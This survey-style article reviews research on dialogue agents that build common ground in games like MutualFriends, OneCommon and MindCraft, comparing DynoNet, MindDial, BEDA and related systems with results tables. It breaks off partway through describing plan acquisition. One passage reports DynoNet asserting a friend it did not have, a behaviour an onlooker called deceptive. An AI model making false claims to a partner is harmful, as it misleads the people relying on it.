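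A recurrent neural network reads and writes messages one word at a time. Before writing each word, it applies attention to the graph by giving every node a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and taking the weighted average of the nodes' vectors. It then either picks a word from its vocabulary or copies the name of a node, such as "Google". The network represents a company only by its type and its position in the graph, so it can mention companies that were not in its training data.

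DynoNet stores who said what, and about which values, but has no separate estimate of what its partner believes. If the partner writes that none of their friends went to Columbia, the Columbia node changes, and after thousands of training dialogues the network may well have learned to stop mentioning Columbia. But the graph has no entry for "the partner has no friends from Columbia" or "the partner suspects Jessica" that a researcher could check against the truth. Researchers later used another game, MindCraft, to test whether hidden features of this kind reflect beliefs. Unlike Khebour and colleagues' tracker, the graph also doesn't separate values that one player has proposed from values that both have accepted.

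### DynoNet against itself and with people

To measure what the changing graph contributed, He and colleagues built a second version, StanoNet, whose graph stays fixed once the dialogue starts, so the text network's running memory has to hold everything the players say. They also wrote a rule-based agent that gives each friend and value a weight. When the partner mentions something, the agent adjusts the weights in one direction, or in the other if the message contains a word like "no" or "none". It speaks in fixed templates.

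In testing, each agent conversed first with a copy of itself (self-play) and then with people on 200 new pairs of lists. The people did not know whether their partner was a program. Afterwards they rated their partner from 1 to 5. At least five other people also rated the partner after reading the conversation alongside one player's list.

| Agent | Success in self-play | Success with people | Cooperation, rated by partners | Cooperation, rated by onlookers | Values mentioned in self-play |
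|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynoNet | 0.96 | 0.87 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| StanoNet (static graph) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Rules | 0.90 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Human | 0.82 | 0.89 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

(For humans, "self-play" means two people playing each other in the original collection.)

The gap between DynoNet's success rate of 0.96 and the human rate of 0.82 overstates DynoNet's advantage. Programs don't abandon games, and they had up to 46 turns, as many as the slowest human pair in the test set. They could also select again after a wrong choice. The success rates per dialogue and per selection imply that a pair of DynoNets made nearly four selections in an average game, while a pair of people made just over two. A win takes at least two, so some of DynoNet's wins were probably second or third guesses. Guessing can be effective in this kind of game. On a similar one, Eisenstein,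 Huot and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-PingEval* that proposing random records for 16 turns beat every language model they tested except Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode.

The comparison with StanoNet is fairer, because both agents could guess. Writing the conversation into the graph raised the success rate by 18 percentage points in self-play and 11 with people, so keeping track of what has been said makes this agent a better partner.

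The rule-based agent won as often as DynoNet when it played with people. It did so by giving out a lot of information, and in self-play it mentioned almost twice as many values as DynoNet. Its partners' biggest complaint was that it wasn't listening. Partners rated DynoNet higher for cooperation (3.8 versus 3.5), a statistically significant difference that a score based only on task success would not have shown.

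DynoNet also made false statements. In one game, its human partner said that all her friends preferred mornings, and DynoNet replied that one of its own morning friends liked the outdoors, though it had no such friend. It can easily make this kind of error because it can give high weights to "morning" and "outdoors" without checking that both belong to the same person. He et al. report that it was mostly accurate about single values and less reliable when a message combined several. The players in this game still found the right friend, so the false claim did not lower the success rate.

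The partner could not have caught the error, because she couldn't see DynoNet's list. The onlookers could see it, and they rated DynoNet 4.1 for correctness, compared with 4.4 for the rule-based agent, which always tells the truth, and 4.3 for people, who are sometimes careless. They rated the agents about the same on cooperation. Their comments suggest that they paid more attention to spelling, slang and prompt answers than to whether a reply dealt with what the partner had just said. One DynoNet partner complained, "I replied twice that I only had indoor friends and was ignored." An onlooker who read the same conversation found the agent very human-like, partly because it was being deceptive.

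### Two beliefs before every reply

MindDial (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*), a later system for the same game, adds the estimate that DynoNet lacks. Before each reply, MindDial prompts a language model twice, once for its own belief about who the mutual friend is and once for what it thinks its partner believes. The model answers in a fixed format, writing "unknown" for any attribute it is unsure about. MindDial then gives both answers back to the model and prompts it for a message that will align them and resolve the unknowns.

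Here is how this works with three friends each. The lists are invented, but they follow an example in Qiu and colleagues' appendix.

| Ana's friends | Ben's friends |
|---|---|
| Diane, drama, evenings | Diane, drama, evenings |
| Diane, tennis, mornings | Joe, yo-yoing, mornings |
| Joe, chess, evenings | Ruth, drama, mornings |

Ben starts by asking whether any of Ana's friends like yo-yoing. None do, so her first-order belief about the mutual friend stays at "unknown" for name, hobby and time. Her second-order belief is that Ben has a yo-yoing friend in mind. The two beliefs differ on the hobby, so she replies, "No yo-yoing here," and her second-order belief goes back to "unknown".

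Ben then asks, "Anyone called Diane who likes drama?" Both of Ana's beliefs are now "Diane, drama, time unknown". Since they match and only the time is missing, she answers that Diane prefers evenings. Ben checks his list and selects Diane.

This second-order belief covers only which friend Ben has in mind, not what he knows about Ana's list, such as that she has two Dianes. The format also can't record what the players have ruled out. After Ana's "no", the hobby goes back to "unknown", as it was before Ben asked, and only the transcript shows that it isn't yo-yoing. *MindDial*, an earlier workshop version, also tracked a third level, a "common belief" derived from the gap between the other two, but the later experiments compare only the first-order and second-order beliefs.

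Qiu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they only prompted, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, which they also trained on the game. All four models are now old. The table gives the percentage of self-play games in which both agents picked the right friend.

| Model | No beliefs | First-order only | Second-order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 24.67 | 28.33 | 29.33 | 28.33 |
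| LLaMA-2 13B | 36.33 | 42.00 | 39.33 | 44.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.67 | 18.33 | 12.33 | 24.33 |
| GPT-4 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 69.67 | 76.00 |

GPT-3.5 more than doubled its success rate with both beliefs, while GPT-4 barely improved. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of games out of 300, so GPT-4 probably won three more games. GPT-4 did worse with the second-order belief alone than with neither belief. The larger LLaMA model won more often with both beliefs, but its conversations averaged 8.9 turns instead of 6.6.

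The beliefs also have to be fairly accurate to help. GPT-4 estimated the partner's belief with a precision of 76%, GPT-3.5 with 70%, and the two LLaMA models with only 38% and 30%. When Qiu and colleagues had one model estimate the beliefs and another write the messages, better estimators generally led to more wins. The larger LLaMA model won fewer games with beliefs from either LLaMA model than with no beliefs, so its gain in the table presumably came from a stronger model's estimates.

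It is less clear what these accuracy figures measure. Qiu and colleagues labelled the correct beliefs by counting a value only if a player had mentioned it and nobody had rejected it. After Ben's question about Diane and drama, the correct first-order belief about the time is therefore labelled "unknown". But Ana has only one Diane who likes drama, so she can find the time in her own list. A model that did the same would apparently be marked wrong.

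Qiu and colleagues also recruited 16 students to play this game and a negotiation game with GPT-3.5. On MutualFriends the success rate was 62.5% with beliefs and 57.14% without. Players enjoyed the version with beliefs more (7.63 out of 10, against 5.29) but found the two about equally cooperative (8.88 and 8.57). The success rates would fit five wins in eight games with beliefs and four in seven without, and the ratings fit the same numbers of games. With so few games, the difference in success could easily be chance.

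None of the language models came close to DynoNet's 96% in self-play. DynoNet is a far smaller network, but it had trained on thousands of human dialogues of this game. The language-model agents also had to stop after 20 turns and were prompted to mention as few friends and attributes as possible, which may have hurt their performance. GPT-4 was the more efficient player per turn.

### Thinking about the partner, or just thinking

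MindDial's agents answer two questions before each reply, while the agents without beliefs answer none. The gain might therefore come from considering the partner or from doing any reasoning before replying. Qiu and colleagues did not include an agent that did the same amount of extra reasoning about something else.

In the ablation, the first-order question, which asks about Ana's own view of the solution, accounts for most of GPT-3.5's improvement. The second-order question adds 6 points when the first-order belief is already included, and fewer than 2 on its own. So roughly 2 to 6 points of GPT-3.5's nearly 14-point gain depend on estimating what the partner believes, and even those came with an additional reasoning step.

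*BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, December 2025) reports the missing comparison. Three of the people behind it had also worked on MindDial. GPT-3.5 won 32.6% of its games with a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model reason step by step before replying, and the same share with a self-reflection prompt. Neither prompt involved estimating the partner's beliefs, but both did better than MindDial, which won 24.3%. With GPT-4, chain-of-thought won 77.9%, self-reflection 76.5% and MindDial 76.0%, all within 3 points of the plain model.

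This is strong evidence but not quite a controlled test. Li and colleagues probably copied the MindDial scores from Qiu and colleagues instead of rerunning the agent, since the scores match and lack the word counts given for most of the other results. Other details of the prompts may have differed. Extra reasoning doesn't always help, and chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o-mini's success from 68.8% to 62.2%. Still, general reasoning is enough to explain MindDial's gain with GPT-3.5, and MindDial hardly improved GPT-4.

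*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that involved no dialogue. A simulated human and a robot, each controlled by a language model, did household tasks together. Letting an agent see what its partner was doing reduced wasted effort for all four models tested. Making it predict the partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. The agents predicted actions rather than beliefs, so the result bears on MindDial only indirectly, but it shows that explicitly modelling a partner can make an agent perform worse.

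### Beliefs as constraints on what to say

Li and colleagues argue that MindDial gives the model every belief it has estimated, with no principle for deciding which ones to use. Their system, BEDA, instead uses the estimates to constrain what an agent may talk about.

It needs a fixed list of *events*, which are statements that may be true or false. For a cooperative game, agent A may tell agent B about an event *E* only if both of these hold:

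*P*_A(*E*) ≥ 1 − ε

*P*_A(*K*_B *E*) ≥ 1 − ε

*P*_A is the probability that A assigns, *K*_B *E* means "B knows that *E*", and ε is a small tolerance. With ε at 0.1, A must be at least 90% sure that the statement is true and at least 90% sure that B knows it. Li and colleagues call this an alignment act. For competitive games, they define an adversarial act, in which A must be confident that B does *not* know the statement. The program treats all permitted events as equally good, and a language model then writes the message.

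Taken literally, the cooperative rule would have two players tell each other only what the other already knew, and they would never find the mutual friend. In MutualFriends, BEDA avoids this by applying the rule to events of the form "Ben suspects that the mutual friend's hobby is drama". Ben knows his own suspicions, so to follow the rule, the other player mostly has to identify them correctly.

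A small trained classifier estimates, for each message, attribute and value, the probability that the partner thinks the mutual friend has that value. Li and colleagues had two GPT-3.5 agents play 1,000 games and asked each speaker, after every message, what it currently believed about the mutual friend. They used the answers to build 67,690 training and test examples, half of them deliberately false. The classifier was right on 90.1% of the examples it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%. Its labels come from what the partner said it believed, which is closer to a real second-order belief than a list of the values somebody has mentioned.

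In the game with Ana and Ben, the classifier should pick out "Diane" and "drama" after Ben's second question and leave out "tennis". Ana's language model then receives a prompt with the information that Ben is considering a Diane who likes drama, and with instructions to check its own list for a match and to give all of a friend's attributes when describing one. Ana would answer, "Yes, Diane, drama, evenings," and Ben could select Diane.

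Ben learns about the evenings because of the instruction to give all the attributes, not because of the formula. The constraint is also weaker than it sounds, because it controls which beliefs go into the prompt, but the language model can still write anything.

*Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter constraint in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own. In one situation, the right move depended on what a partner thought the player knew. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 20% of the time, whether or not its prompt described everyone's beliefs. When a program used the beliefs to cut the model's options to three ranked moves, the model chose correctly every time. The samples were small, and ranking the moves had already solved much of the problem. But the result supports Li and colleagues' main idea, that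 how an agent uses a belief estimate matters as much as having one.

On MutualFriends, Li and colleagues compared BEDA with MindDial, the two general reasoning prompts, and a version of BEDA that used random beliefs. The table shows the percentage of games won in self-play.

| Model | No beliefs | Chain-of-thought | Self-reflection | Random beliefs | MindDial | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
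| GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 | 33.3 | – | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.1 | 15.9 | – | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.7 | 62.3 | 37.7 | 41.1 | – | 64.1 |

BEDA had the best score for four of the five models, and its games were shorter than the plain agent's for all of them except GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 9.3 points over the agent without beliefs, but most of that comes from GPT-3.5, and the average for the other four models is 4.0 points. Compared with the best prompt without beliefs for each model, BEDA scored 8.5 points higher with GPT-3.5, 4.6 higher with GPT-4 and less than 2 higher with GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen model, but 1.4 lower with the smaller Qwen model.

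BEDA's gains over the plain agent with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also be partly due to the prompts. For these two models, the scores without beliefs match MindDial's published ones too, and those agents had instructions to mention as little as possible. BEDA's agents had instructions to describe each friend in full. In a sample game with GPT-4, the agent without beliefs opened by asking about a single attribute, whereas BEDA's agent opened with a friend's major, employer and preferred location. An agent without beliefs might have scored closer to BEDA's agent if it had also been told to describe each friend in full.

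Random beliefs cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 68.8% to 33.3%, the smaller Qwen model's from 33.3% to 15.9%, and the larger one's from 55.7% to 41.1%. The models evidently act on the beliefs they get, and false ones mislead them, as the results with MindDial's weak estimators had already suggested. These drops don't show how much correct beliefs help, because an agent with random beliefs has to overcome bad information that an agent without beliefs never receives.

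Li and colleagues also left out games in which a model broke the required answer format, so the results may overstate how well a model played if it often did so. They dropped the LLaMA models after a 50-game trial in which no method got them above 5%.

The constraints are meant to stop agents from repeating offers that have already been rejected. In the transcripts without them, two GPT-4 agents sometimes did this. One agent offered a friend who had studied microbiology. The other rejected that friend and offered one who had studied senior high education. After that offer was rejected too, they went back to the friend who had studied microbiology. Li and colleagues report that BEDA reduces such loops.

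BEDA does not stop a model from misreading its own list. In one failed game between GPT-3.5 agents, BEDA estimated that Alex had in mind someone from the University of Redlands who liked mornings and the outdoors. Bob had exactly one such friend, whose hobby was foraging, but he announced that they had found a friend who kept fancy animals, which he called "close enough to 3D printing". His final answer matched nobody on his list.

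## OneCommon: agreeing on a dot that each player sees differently

A player of MutualFriends who reads "Columbia" either has a friend from Columbia or doesn't, but many things that people have to agree on have no fixed name. *A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) introduced a game called OneCommon to test agents on such things. Two players look at a board of scattered grey dots, each through their own round window. Each window shows exactly seven dots, and four, five or six of them appear in both windows. The players take turns typing messages until each of them picks a dot, and they win if they pick the same one. Each player gets a single pick and cannot see the other's.

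### Why dots are harder than names

The plan "pick the darkest dot" would win every game if both players could see the whole board, but it can fail when each sees only part of it. The darkest dot in Ana's view may lie outside Ben's. Ben's view also has a darkest dot, so he will agree to the plan and pick the wrong one.

The words are also vague, because position, size and shade all vary continuously. Players call a dot "black" when it is only the darkest one they can see, and they say "triangle" for any three dots that look enough like one. A "yes" from Ben can therefore mean that he sees Ana's dot or that he sees a different one that fits her description. Players compensate with longer, more careful messages, which average about 12 words, compared with 5 in MutualFriends. Words like "slightly" and "somewhat" appear about nine times per 100 messages, while MutualFriends players hardly used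 them.

Udagawa and Aizawa collected 6,760 dialogues from Mechanical Turk workers. They banned picks in the first minute to discourage guessing and gave workers feedback on how to play better. Pairs still won only 66% of games with four shared dots, 77% with five and 87% with six.

The same researchers had annotators mark which dots each description referred to in the 5,191 successful games. In one example from *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding* (2019), a player describes three small circles "almost in a line", and the partner replies "I think I see it" but has other dots in mind. In another, a player describes a group of five dots, and the partner has three that "could be part of that". Good players test such partial matches. In one game, a player asks whether the larger of the partner's two dots is slightly to the left of the other, and agrees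 to pick it only after the partner confirms this.

The annotations also exposed a weakness in a neural network that Udagawa and Aizawa had trained on the game. It predicted a player's final pick correctly 69% of the time, but matched a description to exactly the right dots only 34% of the time. The two kinds of success were only weakly correlated (0.23). In one self-play game, a copy of the network proposed picking "the large black dot", but its own resolver did not match the phrase to any dot.

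### Resolving references first

Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021), in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, built an agent around the step that the earlier network did badly. Suppose the agent plays Ana, and Ben writes that he has a large grey dot with a small black one below it. The agent then does the following:

1. It marks the two descriptions in Ben's message.
2. A *resolver* matches each description to a set of Ana's own dots, which may be empty. With seven dots there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets. The resolver scores how well each dot fits the words, how the dots within a set relate to each other (for phrases like "three in a line") and how one set relates to the next ("below it"). It chooses the combination with the best total.
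3. It updates a memory that holds one vector for each of Ana's dots, an idea adapted from DynoNet's graph. It also sets a marker to "yes" if every description matched something in Ana's view, or "no" if any description matched nothing.
4. It proposes sets of dots to mention next.
5. It writes 100 candidate messages for each proposal and chooses one.

To choose, the agent runs the resolver on its own candidate messages, as a simulated listener. It scores each set of dots *r* and message *u* as

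*L*(*r*, *u*) = *P*_M(*r*)^*a* × *P*_U(*u* | *r*)^*b* × *P*_R(*r* | *u*)^*c*

*P*_M is the probability of mentioning those dots at this point, *P*_U is the probability of describing them in those words, and *P*_R is the probability that the simulated listener picks out the intended dots. Fried and colleagues set the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to 0, 0.001 and 0.999. Making a message's wording a thousand times less probable therefore lowers its score by less than 1%. The probabilities of the dots and the wording still determine which candidates the agent considers, but the final choice among them depends almost entirely on the simulated listener. If Ana has two large black dots, "the large black dot" might score about 0.5, and adding "next to the tiny grey one" could raise that to 0.9.

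The table shows what each part contributed in self-play on the hardest boards, where the players share four dots.

| Agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| Earlier network, reimplemented | 50.7% |
| New agent without memory or relations between dots | 42.3% |
| New agent without memory | 52.6% |
| New agent | 58.5% |
| New agent with simulated listener | 62.4% |
| Pairs of people in the original corpus | 65.8% |

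Remembering which dots had come up added about 6 points, and the simulated listener added 4.

Fried and colleagues were also the first to test OneCommon agents with people. In 718 games on boards with four shared dots, Mechanical Turk workers played with the new agent, the earlier network or another worker. The new agent won 50% more often than the earlier network and about as often as pairs of workers did. Udagawa and Aizawa had coached their workers individually, but these workers received no such coaching, so the human standard was lower than in the original corpus. Workers who did well with other people did substantially worse with the agent. Some of that gap arises because choosing workers for their wins with people guarantees a high score for human pairs, but the agent is still not as good a partner as a skilled person.

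The simulated listener also has a serious limitation, which Fried and colleagues acknowledge. It uses Ana's dots rather than Ben's, so it can test whether a description is clear to someone with Ana's view, but it can't detect a similar dot that only Ben sees.

### Which dots does the partner see?

One of the agent's lost games with a person shows the consequence. The agent said that it had one large black dot by itself, the person confirmed having it too, and they picked different dots. Chiu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Modeling Perspective-Dependent Ambiguity in Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, use this game to illustrate what psychologists call the egocentric heuristic, which is interpreting descriptions mainly from one's own point of view. (People with different maps misread each other in similar ways, as the Map Task will show.)

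Their 2022 planner instead keeps a probability for every possible set of shared dots. It also allows for dots that only the partner can see and that might fit the agent's description. Two copies of this planner, exchanging exact symbols instead of sentences, won 85.2% of games on the hardest boards. When Chiu and colleagues removed the allowance for private dots, the rate fell to 77.0%. This is a cleaner test than most in this field because only one part of the partner model changed. But the agents could not misunderstand each other's messages, and each partner behaved much as the model assumed.

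In *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue*, Chiu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2023) added language. Suppose the agent has asked about a triangle of dark dots, and Ben replies, "Yes, is there a small grey one below it?" GPT-4 turns the question into three lines of Python that require a dot to be small, grey and below the dots mentioned before. A program then runs this code on the agent's own view and returns every group of dots that fits. If several groups fit, the agent assumes Ben means the most compact one.

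The functions for "small" and "grey" are hand-written and use fixed cut-offs. Chiu and colleagues point out that their system does not handle meanings that depend on context, so it will struggle with a partner who calls the darkest of several pale dots "black".

After interpreting the message, the agent uses Bayes' rule, as the Cards agents did, to update its belief about which dots are shared. Before the first message, it assumes that dots close to each other are likely to be either all shared or all unshared, because each window covers one continuous patch of the board.

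### Choosing the next question

The agent asks the question with the largest *expected information gain*, meaning the one that should most reduce its uncertainty about the shared dots, averaged over the partner's possible answers. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

In a small example with simplified numbers, Ana can ask about a single large black dot or about a close pair, a small light dot above a medium grey one. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Ben sees the single dot and the same chance that he sees the pair. If he sees what she asks about, he says yes with probability 0.95.

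Ben may also say yes because he sees different dots that match the description. With four shared dots, he has three that Ana can't see. The 2022 planner sorts dots into three sizes and three shades, giving nine equally likely kinds. The chance that at least one of Ben's three private dots is large and black is 1 − (8/9)³, or about 0.30. The chance that they include both kinds in the pair is about 0.07. To allow for occasional wrong answers, suppose Ben says yes with probability 0.3 when he doesn't share the single dot and 0.1 when he doesn't share the pair.

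If Ana asks about the pair and Ben says yes, her belief that they share it becomes

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

The other cases work the same way.

| Question | Answer | Chance of this answer | Belief afterwards | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dot | Yes | 0.625 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| Single dot | No | 0.375 | 0.07 | 0.35 bits |
| Pair | Yes | 0.525 | 0.90 | 0.45 bits |
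| Pair | No | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.30 bits |

Asking about the single dot leaves 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.35 ≈ 0.63 bits of uncertainty on average, a gain of 0.37. Asking about the pair leaves 0.38 bits, a gain of 0.62, so Ana should ask about the pair. The real program makes this comparison over all 128 possible sets of shared dots.

Chiu and colleagues' agent stops asking and proposes a dot once its estimated chance of success is above 0.8. In the example, it would propose after a yes about the pair but not after a yes about the lone black dot, which is the kind of answer the agent in the lost game accepted.

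The agent also learns from a "no". In one published game, the agent and its human partner rejected each other's first few descriptions, and the agent used the refusals to narrow down what they shared until they found a dot and won. MindDial's beliefs would have gone back to "unknown" after each refusal. However, this agent tracks only what Ben can see, not what Ben thinks *Ana* can see.

### Results with people in 2023

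Chiu and colleagues recruited 19 workers to play on the hardest boards with the new agent, with Fried and colleagues' agent or with each other. The self-play figures come from 200 separate games, except for the human figure, which comes from the original corpus.

| Agent | Won with people | Games with people | Average turns | Words per message from the human partner | Won in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
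| Code and planning (2023) | 68.8% | 96 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 84.0% |
| Reference-centric (2021) | 55.6% | 117 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 63.5% |
| GPT-4 with two example games | – | – | – | – | 19.0% |
| Human | 67.6% | 74 | 5.0 | 15.1 | 65.8% |

The new agent's 13-point lead over the 2021 agent is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The new agent won about as often as pairs of people did (66 of 96 games against 50 of 74), but with so few games the true rates could differ by ten points in either direction. The strongest human players again did better with each other than with the agent. Unlike the 2021 agent, though, the new one won more often when its human partner was more skilled, which suggests that it used what good players told it.

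How much of the lead comes from tracking the shared dots is less clear, because the 2023 agent differs from its predecessor in how it reads, plans and writes, and Chiu and colleagues did not test it with people after removing one of these parts. GPT-4 alone was not enough. Two copies of it won 19% of their games, compared with 4/49, or about 8%, for players picking at random. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to the copies being too agreeable and settling on a dot without properly checking it.

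The agent's success rate was 15 points lower with people than in self-play. Two copies of the agent apply the same cut-off for "small", so they never disagree about the word, but a person may use a different one. People also gave the agent less information, writing 7 words per message to it and 15 to each other, probably because its fixed questions ("Do you see a pair of dots, where...") can be answered with a plain yes or no. The shorter messages may be why its games took more turns.

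### When the dots move

In all these games, a dot that both players can see stays still. *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2021) introduces a version in which the dots drift along curves before each pick. After every successful round, both windows shift and the players have to agree again, for up to five rounds. No dot can stay in both views for more than three picks in a row, so the players cannot keep relying on a dot they agreed on earlier.

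Udagawa and Aizawa collected 5,617 of these dialogues. Pairs of people won 3.31 rounds on average, and just over half won all five. For comparison, they trained a neural network similar to their earlier one. Its input includes the positions of the dots and a mark on the dot it picked in the previous round. The table shows the share of rounds won.

| Round | Two people | Network with a person |
|---|---|---|
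| First | 80.5% | 44.5% |
| Later, last dot still in both views | 96.7% | 81.9% |
| Later, last dot gone from at least one view | 86.6% | 44.4% |

When the old dot is still there, two people can settle the round with a message like "same again?". When it has gone, they use it as a landmark. One player had lost a light dot but could still see "the darker one that was on its left". This may be why people do better after losing a dot than in the first round, when they start from nothing. (Only pairs that won the first round get to play later ones, so they are also likely to be better players.)

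The network shows no such improvement. It can maintain an agreement but does not use it to reach a new one. It won an average of only one round per game with people. Its success depends heavily on the mark. In self-play with four shared dots, removing the mark cut its success from 99% to 86% when the old dot was still visible and from 49% to 29% when it was out of sight. The mark does not record how the dot related to its neighbours, which is what people talk about once the dot is out of sight.

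Movement gave people more to talk about. With four shared dots, they won 73% of first rounds, compared with 66% in the original game. More of their messages described how a dot had moved than where it had ended up. The network barely used information about movement. It did slightly better without it in self-play, but its average with people fell from 1.00 to 0.79 rounds.

### What newer models do with two partial views

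Nobody appears to have published a OneCommon score for a language model from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4's 19% is weak evidence about current models. The closest recent test, *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), gave two copies of a model pictures of the same furnished room from different views. One copy had to answer a question, such as how many shelves the room contained, and could exchange messages with the other for up to ten rounds.

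On the 250 questions that people also attempted, human pairs got 95% right and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning, got 72%. Guessing would score 30%. In the full set of 1,250 questions, Gemini got 92% right on those most like OneCommon, where it only had to find an object visible in both pictures. It did much worse when it had to work out directions or check a map of the whole room.

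Part of the difficulty came from the conversation. A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 78% when one copy received both pictures and 68% when two copies had to talk. Sikarwar and colleagues examined 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, and 46% of the errors they found involved matching objects between the two views. Some were "instance merging", where the agents mistook two different objects for the same one, as the players in the lost game did with their black dots.

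People make these mistakes too, but they usually catch them. Another Gemini model, which had both pictures and the correct answer, judged whether each conversation had gone wrong and whether the pair had recovered. By its count, human pairs recovered 79% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 28%. People also used fewer words, about 200 per conversation, while the models averaged 438. The human pairs soon settled on a few objects that both could see and described everything else in relation to those, but the Gemini models kept bringing up new ones.

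## MindCraft: whether predicting a partner's beliefs helps build a joint plan

To check an agent's estimate of its partner's beliefs, researchers need to know what the partner believes, and the human transcripts of MutualFriends and OneCommon do not record that. In *MINDCRAFT*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) collected this information from pairs of players building things in the video game Minecraft. Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered pop-up questions on what they believed about the task and each other.

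The goal of each game is to make one material, such as an emerald block. Players make new materials by hitting certain blocks with a tool or by stacking two blocks, which merges them into one. A game takes 7 to 11 steps, and each player sees only part of the recipe. In one game, player A knows how to make yellow wool but not what it is used for. Player B knows that yellow wool is used to make cobblestone, which is used to make the emerald block, but not how to make yellow wool. Each player also has tools that work on some blocks and not others, so neither could finish alone even with the whole recipe. They communicate by typed chat, and each sees the world only from their own position.

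Twenty-nine people played 100 games, which lasted about seven and a half minutes on average and contained about 20 chat exchanges each.

### Asking both players the same question

The pop-up asks three kinds of question. One player answers about the partner while the partner answers about themselves:

- Completed tasks: "Has the other player made blue wool until now?" and "Have you created blue wool?"
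- Knowledge: whether the other player knows how to make a certain material, and whether the partner in fact does.
- Current task: what the other player is making right now, and what the partner says they are making.

Bara and colleagues measure common ground as the share of these pairs in which the two answers match. This is looser than mutual acceptance, because a match shows that one player's second-order belief is correct but not that the partner knows it is. Ana's secret read receipt would therefore count as common ground under this measure.

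Answers about completed tasks matched about 80% of the time throughout a game, while answers about knowledge matched more often as the game went on. Matches on the current task rose the most, from about 12% to over 60%. Bara and colleagues conclude that players' beliefs about each other become more aligned the longer they work together. That probably explains part of the rise, but guessing also gets easier near the end, when there are few materials left to make. Players who disagreed about the current task had exchanged significantly fewer messages in the 75 seconds before the pop-up than players who agreed, which is better evidence that talking helped.

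A pilot of 32 games varied whether the two players had the same tools and the same recipe.

| Tools | Recipe | Chat exchanges per game | Matches: completed tasks | Matches: knowledge | Matches: current task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 10 | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Same | Split | 15 | 65% | 73% | 23% |
| Split | Same | 22 | 78% | 59% | 44% |
| Split | Split | 28 | 65% | 38% | 31% |

Players with the same tools and recipe talked least and were worst at saying what their partner was doing, presumably because they could work separately. Splitting the tools made players talk more than splitting the recipe did. The percentages appear to come from only 17 to 27 question pairs per row, so small differences between rows mean little.

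### Training a network to answer for a player

Bara and colleagues then trained neural networks to take one player's place and answer the questions about the partner. Each network receives that player's part of the recipe, one video frame per second from their viewpoint, and the chat so far. An answer is correct if it matches what the partner said about themselves.

MindCraft reports F1 scores. For a yes-or-no label, F1 is twice the number of cases the network correctly marks "yes", divided by the sum of the number it marks "yes" and the number where "yes" is correct. For questions with several possible answers, the score is the average of each answer's F1, weighted by how common the answer is. For each input, the table gives the score of the better of two network types, on a scale from 0 to 100.

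| Question about the partner | Chat only | Video only | Chat and video | The players themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 45.1 | 53.6 | 45.6 | 67.0 |
| Knowledge | 49.0 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 58.0 |
| Current task | 8.1 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 46.0 |

Video alone gave the best predictions for completed tasks. Bara and colleagues sensibly explain that players can see what has appeared in the world, so they don't need to talk about it. But adding the chat to the best video network lowered its score from 53.6 to 43.9. A network that used both sources well could have ignored the chat if it didn't help, so the drop probably has more to do with training on only 60 games than with the value of language. The test set was also small. The same networks scored 67 to 69 for partner knowledge on the 20 validation games, but 46 to 49 on the 20 test games.

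The networks were very poor at predicting what the partner was currently making, and unlike the human players, they did not improve during the game. Bara and colleagues suggest that an agent would do better to ask its partner, which these networks could not do because they worked from recordings.

### From beliefs to missing pieces of a plan

A correct belief about a partner is useful to a team only if it helps with the task. Bara, Ma and colleagues (2023) therefore posed a different problem, *collaborative plan acquisition*, in *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue*. They recorded 60 more games for it on the same platform. Each agent has to work out which parts of the full recipe it lacks and which its partner lacks.

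They represent the full recipe as a directed graph *P* = (*V*, *E*). The nodes *V* are materials, and an edge in *E* from *d* to *c* means that *c* needs *d*. All the ingredients of a material have to be ready before anyone can make it. Agents *i* and *j* both know all the nodes, but each starts with only some of the edges, *E*ᵢ and *E*ⱼ, and between them they have every edge. Agent *i* has two tasks:

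1. find its own missing knowledge, *E* \ *E*ᵢ (the edges in the full plan that are not in its own), by considering every pair of nodes that its own plan does not already connect;
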